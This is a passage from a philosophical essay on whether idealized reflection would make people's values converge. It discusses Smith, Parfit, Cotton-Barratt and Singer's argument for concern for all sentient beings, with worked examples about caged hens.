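Few people contradict themselves as flatly as the diner, so his case alone may not justify abandoning a theory. Clara's predicament is much more common. Street can say that Clara's deeper commitments take priority, which resolves the conflict if one of her three judgments is shallow. If all three are deep, her attitudes may not determine an answer.

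The most promising reply is to accept some indeterminacy. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, Carlsmith doubts that many of a person's plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all of them would reject something, pursuing it is a mistake for that person, even if those selves disagree about much else. Perhaps none of Clara's idealized selves would let the child in front of her drown, but some would buy the suit and others would send the money to the charity. Then she must wade into the pond, but her values do not determine whether she may buy the suit.

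Carlsmith concludes that on open questions people have to decide what to care about, and that they can treat their imagined selves as advisers without having to obey them. Clara can then settle the question of the suit by deciding. But if she does, she can't get it wrong the way Fred did when he asked for box A. Subjectivists turned to idealization so that people could be wrong about their values.

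## What convergence would be, and general reasons to expect it

If Clara's own idealized selves can disagree about a suit, Anna's and Ben's may well disagree about the cages. Values converge when reflection makes different people's values the same, or nearly so. The claim that people would agree if they thought hard enough can mean many things, some much easier to believe than others.

### What a claim of convergence has to specify

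Anyone who claims that values would converge has to say whose values they mean. They could mean those of two friends, all humans, or every being that can reason. Humans share a kind of body, a long childhood and an evolutionary history, so reflection might lead all of them to similar values that are still far from those of an intelligent species that evolved differently.

A claim that people's values would converge also has to say what they would agree on. Suppose Anna and her sister both want fewer children to die of malaria, but Anna would buy bed nets and her sister would pay for vaccines. They share an end and disagree about the means, which a good trial could settle. Anna and Ben may disagree about an end, since he may not care about hens. People can also agree in judgment and still act differently, as Ben would if he came to think the cages were wrong but kept buying the eggs. Will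 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, ask how far we can expect convergence that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational," so that future decision-makers avoid major moral mistakes and want to act well. Calling convergence "accurate" assumes that there is something to get right, so this is a stronger claim than agreement alone.

"Wanting the same thing" is ambiguous. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, gives the example of two people sharing a cake. If both want the same person to have the larger slice, they want the same outcome. If each wants the larger slice for himself, they want the same thing in another sense, but they will quarrel over it. So if reflection turned everyone into an egoist who cared only about their own pleasure, their values would have converged in the second sense, but they would not get along any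 better.

Agreement can also be more or less detailed. Two people might both want to listen to music, or they might both want to play the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but that agreement is too vague to help Anna and Ben. Sobel points out that someone who predicts convergence without saying how detailed it will be can answer any apparent disagreement by describing what people want more vaguely. They should also say whether they expect people to agree about everything, most things or just a few.

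Finally, whether people would converge depends on the procedure for reflection. Firth's ideal observer and Rawls's reflective equilibrium, for example, could differ in how many people they lead to agree. Some procedures make convergence trivial. If people count as having reflected properly only once they oppose the cages, then everyone who reflects properly will oppose them by definition, and we would learn nothing about people from their agreement.

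Convergence is also different from compromise. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012) explain in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* that people who compromise accept a way of settling a dispute and may privately keep their original views, while people who reach a consensus adopt the result as their own view. If Anna and Ben both accept a law that allows cages but makes them bigger, neither has necessarily changed their mind. This compromise may be all that politics needs, but it isn't evidence that their values have changed.

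### From universal agreement to none

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy, describes six possibilities in the online essay *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. They range roughly from universal agreement to none. Dai finds all six plausible and wrote the essay partly to convey that uncertainty.

| What would be true | What reflection would lead to |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and advanced species tend to discover them | Most intelligent beings have similar preferences |
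| There are such facts, but the part of the mind that responds to them only partly controls what a being does | Most intelligent beings share moral values and also have idiosyncratic ones |
| There are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn emotions, drives and conflicting wishes into consistent preferences | Each person has a correct result, which may differ from other people's |
| There is no correct way, but each person's reflection still settles down | Each person reaches values they can call their own, which may differ from other people's |
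| Reflection doesn't settle down even for one person | The result may depend on whether someone had a cup of coffee first |
| There are no facts about what is rational either | No standard determines who has reasoned well |

Dai's list is about what people should value and deliberately leaves out agreement reached by bargaining. It also combines the questions of truth and agreement, because the intelligent beings in the top two rows agree by discovering the same moral facts. One reader replied that evolution could also make their preferences similar. Another added the possibility that no values bind every intelligent being but most humans would share similar values once they were consistent. That could be true under either the third or the fourth row, since neither covers how much people's resulting values would differ.

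People who accept the preference view and also expect agreement usually have this extra possibility in mind. Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating humanity's wishes works best if those wishes overlap. He replied that, in Dai's terms, his view lies between the third row and the fourth. Other readers thought he also believed that human values overlap a great deal.

### Two models of reflection

Two small mathematical models illustrate how reflection could unite people or divide them, but they are not evidence about how people actually change their minds.

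In the first, people take account of one another's views. Morris DeGroot, an American statistician, described in 1974 how a committee could agree on the probability of something by pooling its members' opinions. Each member repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's until the estimates stop changing. Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Consensus and Philosophical Issues*, developed a similar method and applied it to values as well as probabilities, including problems in ethics and politics.

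Suppose Anna and Ben each choose a number from 0 to 1 for how much a hen's comfort should count against cheaper eggs. Anna chooses 0.9 and Ben chooses 0.3. Anna gives her own view a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2. Ben gives Anna's view a weight of 0.4 and his own 0.6. After one round of averaging, Anna's number is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and Ben's is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. They then average again with the same weights.

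| Round | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.038 |
| In the limit | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |

Each round shrinks the gap between their views to 40% of its previous size. Ben gives Anna's view twice the weight she gives his, so her starting view counts for two-thirds of the view they converge on and his for one-third.

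If Anna gave Ben's view no weight and he still gave hers 0.4, she would stay at 0.9 and he would gradually move to 0.9 too. If neither gave the other's view any weight, they would stay at 0.9 and 0.3 forever. Too much deference also prevents agreement. If each gave the other's view all the weight, they would swap numbers every round.

Lehrer thought it dogmatic to give everyone else's opinion no weight. But, as Martini and colleagues reply, only someone who has already accepted the model has to see a refusal to average as dogmatic. They also doubt that repeated averaging makes sense for questions of fact. Once Anna has taken Ben's opinion into account, she learns nothing new about hens from the fact that he has moved toward hers. And the model doesn't explain why people should use this kind of average. If Anna and Ben used a geometric average with the same weights, they would converge on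 about 0.62.

Martini and colleagues think the model works better for disagreements about values, because the weights can stand for how much people care about one another's preferences. If a friend keeps holding out for a Thai restaurant, you learn how much it matters to her, and you may reasonably give way. This is plausible for dinner, but Anna cares about the hens for their own sake. Her wish to get on with Ben gives her no reason to care about them less, and the average doesn't include the hens' preferences.

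In the second model, people reflect alone. Let *x* run from −1, for someone certain that the cages are fine, to 1, for someone certain that they are wrong. Each round of reflection changes *x* according to this rule:

x → x + 0.5(x − x³)

Someone who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.296, then to about 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94, and ends up at 1. When *x* is small, *x*³ is tiny, so each round increases the person's leaning by nearly half. Near 1, *x* and *x*³ are almost equal, so the view stops changing. Someone who starts at −0.2 goes through the same values with minus signs and ends up at −1. The rule might describe people who look harder for arguments that support what they already think.

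Both people end up with views that further reflection wouldn't change, but the views are opposite. How far apart two people start is a poor guide to whether they will agree. People who start at 0.1 and 0.9 end up with the same view, while people who start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up as far apart as the scale allows. For someone who starts that close to the middle, the cup of coffee could determine which view they end up with.

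### Smith's argument from rational desires

The best-known argument that rational people would share desires comes from Michael Smith, who also proposed one of the ideal adviser theories. According to Hubin's *Converging on values* (1999), Smith wanted to reconcile two features of moral claims: they seem objective, and they seem to move people to act. On the usual view, moving someone to act requires a desire, and desires differ from person to person. If all fully rational people would have the same desires, moral claims could be both objective and connected to motivation.

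In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith claimed that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that we have grounds for some confidence that they would. He considered people fully rational if they had no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, reasoned correctly, imagined the options well, were free of conditions such as depression, and had desires that fit together. This definition doesn't require a person to want anything in particular, so the prediction that their desires would converge isn't trivial.

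Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why he thought reasons require convergence. The argument concerns intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake:

1. Desires that give people reasons can't be arbitrary.
2. Beliefs avoid being arbitrary through their connection to the truth, but intrinsic desires are neither true nor false.
3. Coherence isn't enough to stop intrinsic desires from being arbitrary, because people can coherently want very different things.
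4. So an intrinsic desire isn't arbitrary only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism would share it.

Even if this argument works, it shows only that reasons require convergence. Rational people might not converge, and then nobody would have any reasons. Smith expected them to converge partly because moral argument tends to bring people to agree. The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) describes another reason, a parallel with a priori beliefs, which people can justify by thought alone, as in mathematics. Smith suggested that an a priori belief is true if everyone would hold it after making their beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. The post concludes that we have just as much reason to expect convergence in desires as in a priori beliefs.

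That conclusion is too strong. Mathematicians who disagree can usually go through a proof line by line until one of them finds a mistake, but Caligula's values seem to contain no mistake that anyone could point out to him. A defender of Smith could reply that we think this only because nobody has tried to make all of one person's desires fully coherent. That is true, but it is more a reason to be unsure about convergence than a reason to expect it.

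Sobel's first worry is that people's tastes will differ however well they reason. Some will prefer chocolate ice cream and others vanilla. Smith granted this and treated a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. Suppose one person prefers beer and another prefers wine. Both can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a bar that sells good wine, so their desires about what to do in each situation can still match.

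This works for tastes, but Gibbard distinguished tastes from ideals. He disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it. He opposed cruelty unconditionally, and wanted not to be cruel even if he someday came to want to be. By this test, Chloe's liking for vanilla is a taste and Anna's concern for hens is an ideal.

Smith's kind of convergence would therefore require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share the same ideals. People disagree about both. Some want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others would happily give it up once they stopped caring. Sobel adds that many ideals aren't moral. A woman might be determined to live adventurously whatever she later comes to want, and see nothing wrong with people who stay at home. Full convergence would require rational people to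 agree about such ideals too, which is much less plausible than that they would all oppose cruelty.

Sobel also denies that reasons require convergence. Smith worried that without it, people who talk about reasons would be talking about different things. But two people can discuss what a third person has reason to do even if that depends entirely on her desires, just as they can discuss what red wine does to her body. Smith's worry about arbitrariness assumes what he needs to prove, since his opponents think a preference can give someone a reason even if she could rationally have lacked it. Smith's view also implies that someone who reflects perfectly, then learns that other rational people have ended up wanting different things, has no reason to pursue what she wants. This is strange, because she has made no mistake in her own thinking.

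Smith now calls the route he took in 1994 a dead end. He still thinks moral requirements bind everyone who can reflect and act, but he now argues for this from what it is to be an agent, a being that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it. This is closer to Korsgaard's approach, and it faces a similar question about why an agent who values his own abilities must also respect other people's. Sobel's objections still allow that rational people might agree about a good deal of morality, but that is a much weaker claim than Smith's original one.

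### Parfit and agreement under ideal conditions

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit also predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He was a realist, so he didn't think that agreement makes these beliefs true. He needed the prediction to defend the idea that people can recognize moral truths by thinking about them. If Anna learned that someone just as careful and well informed found the opposite of her view obvious, she would know that at least one of them was wrong but not which, like a person whose two good thermometers give different readings.

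The main support for the prediction is that many existing disagreements have causes that would disappear under ideal conditions. Ben's grocery bill may influence his view of the cages, and some people haven't heard the best arguments. Parfit had been more cautious in *Reasons and Persons*, where he wrote that nonreligious ethics was at a very early stage and that nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree as they do in mathematics.

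It is hard to say what counts as a distorting influence. Self-interest is a fair example, because most people already distrust judges who have a stake in the case. But if Ben still didn't care about hens after he gave up eggs, calling his indifference a distortion too would make Parfit's prediction true by definition, a move Parfit himself had criticized in 1984. The prediction is informative only if we can list the distortions before looking at what people conclude.

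### Correcting factual mistakes

Many moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes and would end if people corrected them. This is the least controversial reason to expect some convergence, and Ayer and Stevenson already accepted it.

A theorem proved by the mathematician Robert Aumann in 1976 makes agreement about facts look likely. It shows that two ideally rational people who start with the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing about how probable something is once each person's opinion is fully out in the open between them. But the theorem requires those shared assumptions, and it doesn't imply that people who agree about all the probabilities will want the same things.

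Learning can also change what people want for its own sake, because they may stop believing that something they valued exists. Someone who values people's souls and then stops believing in souls has to decide what to care about instead. The essay *Science-informed normativity* discusses whether such changes make people's values more or less alike, and gives an example of each.

In the first example, an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure meets a utilitarian who cares equally about everyone's. Both accept Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. This changes little for the utilitarian. But the egoist can no longer draw a sharp line around a single future self, so he may start to care somewhat about people who are partly him, which would move his values closer to the utilitarian's. He might instead care less about himself in 30 years, when he will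 be only partly the same person, without caring more about anyone else.

In the second example, two people agree that it is wrong to coerce others. They then come to think of a person as made up of parts that want different things, such as a career, relationships and being good. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, and keeps forcing himself to do his duty. The other decides that guilt is a kind of coercion too, and stops letting the part of her that wants to be good use it against the other parts. The same discovery led them to disagree, even though they started with nearly the same value.

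The essay suggests that standards of rationality may converge more than moral values do, because people who break those standards can end up with much less of what they want. Suppose two people care only about getting rich, and one is slightly more impatient. After a century, the patient one might be twice as rich, which the other could dismiss. After a thousand years, the patient one might be 20,000 times richer, which is much harder to dismiss for someone who cares only about wealth. This is a good argument, but it depends on both people wanting the same thing to begin with.

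Correcting mistakes can also create disagreements. Suppose Anna's neighbor opposes the cages too, but only because he thinks they make the eggs unsafe. If he learned that the eggs were safe, he would stop objecting, and he and Anna would disagree. People often agree about a policy for different reasons, and some of those reasons depend on mistakes. So we can expect better information to change many people's moral views, but not necessarily in the same direction.

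### The convergent morality thesis

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for a much bolder prediction in *Moral ~realism*, a 2024 post for an EA Forum event for unpolished drafts. The "convergent morality thesis" is that more than a tiny fraction of possible minds would want approximately the same things after extrapolation, in Yudkowsky's sense, and that we would end up thinking those things good. Cotton-Barratt calls this something like an empirical counterpart of moral realism, because it predicts agreement without assuming independent moral facts. He gives it a probability of about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, but says the estimate isn't robust.

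The main evidence is how moral reflection seems to work among humans. People often reach new moral views through arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. Cotton-Barratt is also more likely to move toward the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question for a long time than away from them. And if someone were about to get control of the universe, Cotton-Barratt would care mostly about whether they would seriously try to work out what is right, and less about their current moral views. These intuitions are stronger for ethics than for taste in art, but not as strong as for mathematics, and they are stronger for people from similar cultures than for people from very different ones.

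One reader replied that this shows that humans share some moral assumptions and ways of arguing, but not that they share enough to end up agreeing. The reader also suggested that people's views might overlap because they copy one another, in which case a society that had never had contact with ours might reflect just as carefully and reach different conclusions. Copying would also explain why the intuitions are weaker for distant cultures. Another reader pointed out that evolution has often arrived at the same solution more than once, as it did with the eyes of humans and octopuses. Those eyes are similar because light behaves the same way everywhere, and living in groups may pose similar problems for any social species.

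But beings that solve the same problems needn't want the same things. Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that values paperclips above all and another that values staples. Both would probably ban stealing, because a society without theft makes more of either. They would agree about the means and still have different ends. Human morality may have begun in a similar way, as a set of rules that helped people to have more descendants. Cotton-Barratt thinks that it has since outgrown that purpose, and gives three possibilities for where reflection would now lead:

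- Each person would end up with significantly different values, and the agreement we see today would eventually disappear (40%).
- Many humans would agree, but because of peculiarities of human nature that other minds needn't share (15%).
- Human values would converge on something more universal, which at least some alien minds would also reach (45%).

Cotton-Barratt gives the second possibility the lowest probability because it is more complicated than the others, requiring humans to be much closer to one another than to other minds. But humans are that close. They have nearly the same brains and the same kinds of pleasures and pains, and almost all of them grew up depending on other people. So 15% seems low for this possibility, and some probability should probably move to it from both of the others.

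These three figures are conditional on human morality having outgrown its original purpose, so they don't have to match the overall 75%. The thesis could also come true if many kinds of minds reached a shared aim through a grand bargain. A reader objected that people who make a bargain haven't converged, since each still wants what they wanted before. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that bargaining and convergence are clearly distinct. Given the distinction between consensus and compromise, though, the reader is right unless the bargain also changes what the parties want for its own sake.

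Cotton-Barratt's estimates give a 60% chance that many humans would agree after reflection without bargains. But Cotton-Barratt's example of who they might be is people who are trying to be moral and reflective, which excludes Caligula.

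## The argument that reflection leads to concern for all sentient beings

Some people who expect reflective people to agree also predict they would agree that the happiness and suffering of every sentient being matters. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The best-known case for this prediction draws on three philosophers. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that reason gives people grounds to care about others as well as themselves. Peter Singer explained how reasoning might have widened people's concern over time, and extended the argument to animals. Their arguments can be combined into one with six steps, though none of them put it in exactly this form.

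| Premise | What it amounts to on the preference view |
|---|---|
| 1. My suffering matters to me because of how it feels | A description of an attitude that nearly everyone has |
| 2. Other beings' suffering feels the same way to them | A factual claim, which requires no view about values |
| 3. Consistency requires treating like cases alike | A requirement on people who want their judgments to fit together, as most do |
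| 4. Group and species are not relevant differences | A claim that people would stop giving them weight if they reflected |
| 5. Sentience is what gives a being interests | A claim about what interests are, which leaves people free to care about other things too |
| 6. Seeing all this changes what people want | A prediction about psychology |

The conclusion is that people who reflect will come to care about every sentient being. Realists can treat the last premise as a separate question, because they can say that people ought to care about hens whether or not they ever do. People who hold the preference view depend on that premise much more, because if Ben understood everything there was to understand and still didn't care about hens, they would find it hard to say what he was missing.

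### The escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compared reasoning to an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. People may step on for a short ride and end up somewhere they never meant to go. The story goes that Thomas Hobbes once opened Euclid's geometry at a theorem he thought impossible. He traced the proof back to axioms he couldn't reject, so he had to accept the theorem. Similarly, the people who first cut notches in sticks to keep count had no idea that counting would lead to irrational numbers.

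Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way from the evolved habits of helping relatives and returning favors. Once people could ask one another for reasons, a woman who took other people's nuts but let nobody take hers had to explain the difference. "It benefits me" wouldn't satisfy the group, but she might say that the best warriors deserve more. Even if she said this only because she was a good warrior, she would have to accept fewer nuts when her skill declined.

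The same question arises between groups. If "it benefits me" doesn't justify an act to my neighbors, "it benefits my tribe" doesn't seem to justify an act to another tribe. Plato argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks, but he accepted the enslavement of non-Greeks. Singer thinks we can't justify stopping this reasoning until it includes every being whose welfare we can affect.

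He finds some support in the history of religion and philosophy. Confucius and Rabbi Hillel both taught people not to do to others what they would hate to have done to themselves, and the Indian epic the *Mahabharata* contains the same rule. If ethics were only an evolved habit of helping relatives and allies, it would be surprising for such different cultures to produce the same wider standard. This is some evidence that reasoning leads people toward impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, regardless of whose they are. But the rule doesn't specify who counts as "others," and people have lived by it for centuries without applying it to animals.

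The comparison with mathematics also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Hobbes would have contradicted himself if he had accepted Euclid's axioms and rejected the theorem, but it is much less clear that someone who cares only about his own tribe contradicts himself. In Singer's account, people start giving impartial reasons because their neighbors demand them, but a hen can't demand reasons. Singer answers that reasoning follows its own logic once it has started, though whether it does depends on the six premises.

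### What makes pain bad

Street agrees that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and explains this without appealing to realism. She considers defining pain as a sensation that a creature takes, without reflecting, as a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it. The sensation and the dislike usually occur together, but after certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before and no longer mind it.

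A realist who rejects this definition says that a sensation can be pain even if the person who has it doesn't dislike it. Imagine a man with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the feeling in his leg, as people enjoy a massage. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, since he wants to walk, but it isn't plausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. If the realist instead accepts the definition, then a sensation is pain only if the creature that has it dislikes it, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude after all.

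A realist can reply that this is a harmless kind of dependence, because realists already accept that whether the cages are wrong can depend on how the hens feel. Street shows that dislike is part of pain, but that alone does not establish that a sensation someone dislikes is bad only because of that person's attitude.

The argument for universal concern can start from either account. Street's definition of pain doesn't require language or reflection, and Street thinks many or most animals can feel pain in this sense. But Street explains only why pain is bad for the one who has it. Anna's headache gives her a reason to take an aspirin, and nothing in the definition gives Ben a reason to fetch it. Similarly, if Anna's pain is bad for her because she minds it, a hen's pain is bad for the hen because the hen minds it. Ben can accept this without concluding that he has a reason to change which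 eggs he buys.

Which animals feel anything is a factual question. Singer once put the line "somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster," according to Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*, a write-up of a podcast interview. He told the interviewers that a mosquito might be more like a complicated tiny robot. Singer claims that if a mouse and a person feel equal pain, the two pains count equally. He doesn't claim that a mouse's life is worth as much as a person's, since people have interests in ideas and in plans for the future that mice can't have.

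### The consistent egoist

Consistency rules out some selfish views, but not all of them. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that if an act is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between our cases besides our being different people. This rules out the view of a thief who thinks that everyone else should respect property, but not the view that all people should look after themselves, including one's own competitors. Singer admits that this kind of egoism is not self-contradictory. His main objection is that a group would have no reason to adopt a principle that ignores what happens to its members.

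Sidgwick thought an egoist could be refuted only if he claimed that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because he would then have to explain why other people's equal happiness isn't just as good. An egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness makes no claim that extends to anyone else's. Sidgwick also found it self-evident that each person should regard other people's good as much as their own. But he thought the difference between one person and another was real and important, so it also seemed reasonable for people to care especially about their own lives. He never found a satisfactory way to reconcile these two views.

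Nagel tried to close this gap in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a stranger is standing on Ben's foot. Ben wants the pain to stop, but he also resents the stranger, because he thinks his pain gives the stranger a reason to move. So Ben already believes that pain can give a reason to someone who doesn't feel it. When he is standing on somebody else's foot, he must admit that he has a reason to move. Nagel thought that a person who denies this fails to see himself as one person among others who are equally real.

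He compared this with a failure to see the present as one time among others. Like Parfit, Singer thinks it is irrational to ignore future pain. A man does this if he feels a toothache coming on before a month on a remote island but skips the dentist to avoid discomfort today. If that is right, perhaps it is also irrational to ignore pain because it belongs to someone else. The obvious objection is that the man will feel the toothache himself, while Ben will never feel the pain in the stranger's foot.

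Nagel's argument applies to anyone who resents being hurt, which is nearly everyone, so it gives some reason to expect reflective people to care about others. A thorough egoist can avoid this conclusion by giving up resentment and regarding the stranger who hurt him as he would a fallen branch. The argument also doesn't show that Ben should care about other people's pain as much as his own. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel held that everyone has a reason to want a person's headache to stop, but that a person's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro may give nobody else a reason to help.

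### Parents who favor their own children

In 1793, the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which you have time to save only one person, either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books will benefit thousands, or his valet, who is your father. Godwin said you should save Fénelon, and asked "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could justify doing anything else.

Most people would save their own father before someone else's, and they can do so without claiming that he matters more. A daughter can say that all people should save their own parents first. A father can likewise feed his son before a stranger's son and expect the stranger to feed his own son first. Both treat like cases alike, because they count being someone's parent or child as a relevant difference for everybody.

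Singer accepts part of this. Children may do best in a society whose rules tell parents to look after their own, so an impartial person could support such rules. Godwin later granted that saving your father would be a sign of good character. But on Singer's view, favoring one's own family is justified only by its effects on everyone. When people in another country are starving, he thinks a parent ought to keep giving until the family's sacrifice begins to match the benefit to the recipients, though few parents think their duties to their children are so easy to outweigh.

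They might reply that their special duties are obvious. Singer, in *Outsiders*, points out that thinkers in various times and places have found it equally obvious that people owe more to those of their own race or religion. If strength didn't justify those intuitions, it doesn't justify our intuitions about fellow citizens either. This is a good reason to examine such loyalties, but on the preference view, a loyalty that survives examination is as well supported as any value can be. Racial loyalty has often relied on false beliefs about other races, but a mother needs no false beliefs to love her own child more than a stranger's.

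### Taking the side of humans

Many people now accept, at least in principle, that distance and nationality don't matter in themselves. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) describes asking his students to compare a child drowning nearby with a distant child who was just as easy to save. Nearly all said that distance made no moral difference. They raised practical difficulties only after he applied this to their own giving.

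Species is more controversial. Singer popularized the word "speciesism" for a bias in favor of one's own species, by analogy with racism. People often defend the bias by saying that animals can't reason or talk. Singer replies that some humans with severe intellectual disabilities can't either, yet we wouldn't treat them as we treat hens. So either these abilities don't matter as much as people say, or being human matters in itself.

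*Science and Speciesism* lists the English philosopher Bernard Williams among a minority of ethicists who openly defend speciesism. Williams thought that being human counts morally. In his lecture "The Human Prejudice," he argued that reason has no higher rank in the universe than the amazing abilities of insects, and that we value it because it matters to us, as being human does. According to a summary in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accused his opponents of trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe."

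Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices or got rid of us. Someone who thinks species never matters might have to help them. Williams thought the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compared siding with humans to defending one's culture against people who want to absorb it, and he knew how much violence such loyalties had caused.

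Williams had argued that favoring humans differs from racism because racists usually either give no reason for discriminating or invent false ones, while people who favor humans openly treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could treat race as reason enough too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on the grounds that he was describing how actual prejudices work, not how they must work. That is fair, but it doesn't answer an unusually frank racist, who poses the same difficulty for the preference view as the coherent Caligula.

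Savulescu also imagined discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon instead of carbon. Hardly anyone would care, so he concluded that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that the example shows only that biology doesn't matter. The ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics, and the silicon people would still fit it. This is a good reply, but it blurs the line between humans and other animals. We may care about humans because we share a way of life with them, but animals that play, feel fear and look after their young share some of it too.

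Singer's test of an ethical decision is to imagine living the lives of everyone it affects, one after another, and ask which outcome you would prefer. Williams thought that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that this observer would feel all the happiness as well. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation, and compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. But if a mind would break under so much suffering, that is because a mind can bear only so much, which is no reason to discount any of the suffering.

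Williams himself thought people already have reason to extend their sympathies to other animals, and Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing." Anna can oppose the cages even if she believes a hen's pain counts for less than a person's, as long as she thinks it counts for more than slightly cheaper eggs. So even if Williams is right, the argument for universal concern may still succeed in a weaker form, in which reflective people care about all sentient beings but care most about humans.

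Psychologists have a little evidence about which people are likely to give up the bias. Writing on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research institute for practical ethics, they reported that speciesism correlates with racism, sexism and homophobia. Speciesism was weaker among people with more empathy and more open-minded thinking, as Singer would expect. But it didn't correlate with education, and correlations can't show that open-minded thinking caused anyone to care about animals.

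### The last man and other values

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on earth destroying every living thing he can. Routley thought this was wrong even though it harms no other human. Singer could agree, because the man kills animals. But if the animals had already died out and the man were burning the last forests, no being that can feel would ever miss them, and many people still think he would be doing something wrong.

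Singer thinks it is hard to see how cutting down a tree can matter to the tree. When he tries to imagine being a tree or a mountain, he finds only "a perfect blank." We could include trees among the beings whose interests we weigh, but we would find no interests to weigh. This is a good argument that only sentient beings have interests, but it doesn't show that only interests matter.

Moore imagined two worlds in which nobody ever lives, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a heap of filth, and thought the beautiful one was better. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, allows that the beautiful world may be better in itself without being better for anyone, but holds that only what is good or bad for someone counts morally. If so, the last man makes the world worse without doing anything morally wrong. Others would say that making the world worse for no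 reason is wrong.

The preference view doesn't settle this dispute, because people can care about forests as well as about feelings, and can care about what happens after everyone is gone. Anna, for example, can object now to what the last man would do.

People also disagree about which minds count. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses "Vulcans," conscious beings who can see and think but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion, and so are not sentient in the sense used here. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, so our horror doesn't show that a Vulcan's life can go well or badly for the Vulcan.

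Many traditional values have little to do with welfare. People who believe in the sanctity of the dead think it wrong to eat a human corpse, even if the dead person would not have minded and no relatives are left to be upset. An honorable soldier may keep a promise to a dead comrade even though nobody will ever know. Some people think a murderer deserves to suffer even if the punishment deters no one. This last belief is an especially difficult problem for the argument, because someone who holds it may know exactly how the murderer's suffering feels and want it for that reason.

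Some of these values are hard to change. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most called it wrong. They mentioned risks that the story had ruled out, and when those reasons failed, many said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Singer thinks we should trust such reactions less once we know that they come from evolution or custom. But on the preference view, an attitude's origin doesn't make it mistaken, and people who learn that origin may give up the attitude or keep it.

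In 1981 Singer thought one argument covered all these values. Someone who defends honor or sanctity might be stating a personal preference, which we should weigh alongside everyone else's. Or they might be claiming an independent moral truth, and Singer shared Mackie's doubts that any exist. Either way, he thought, we are left with satisfying as many preferences as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

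In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer gave up this argument. Everyone can agree that I am one person among many, but the claim that my interests matter no more than yours is a moral one. If there are no moral truths, that claim is just another preference, and people who care more about honor have no reason to accept it. People who reject it needn't be selfish. Someone can think it is always wrong to push a stranger in front of a train to save five people, even when they are one of the five. Singer now thinks the argument needs objective truths like the ones Sidgwick believed in. Someone who rejects realism can still use the argument to predict what people will come to care about, but not to show that those who care about honor or desert are mistaken.

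### Convinced and unmoved

Ben might accept every step of the argument and still buy the same eggs. Singer knew that many people would react this way. Swindlers can reason brilliantly, and when he wrote the book, 94% of people in Britain didn't give blood, though most of them could surely see the case for doing so.

Singer also thought that Hume was partly right, because reasoning can't move people to act without some desire. But people sometimes come to enjoy a tool for its own sake. They built cars for transport, for example, and then started going for Sunday drives. Singer suggested that, similarly, people first reasoned impartially to justify themselves to their neighbors, and then found that they preferred to live by their conclusions. The psychologist Leon Festinger had argued that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, and try to relieve the discomfort,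 much as hungry people look for food.

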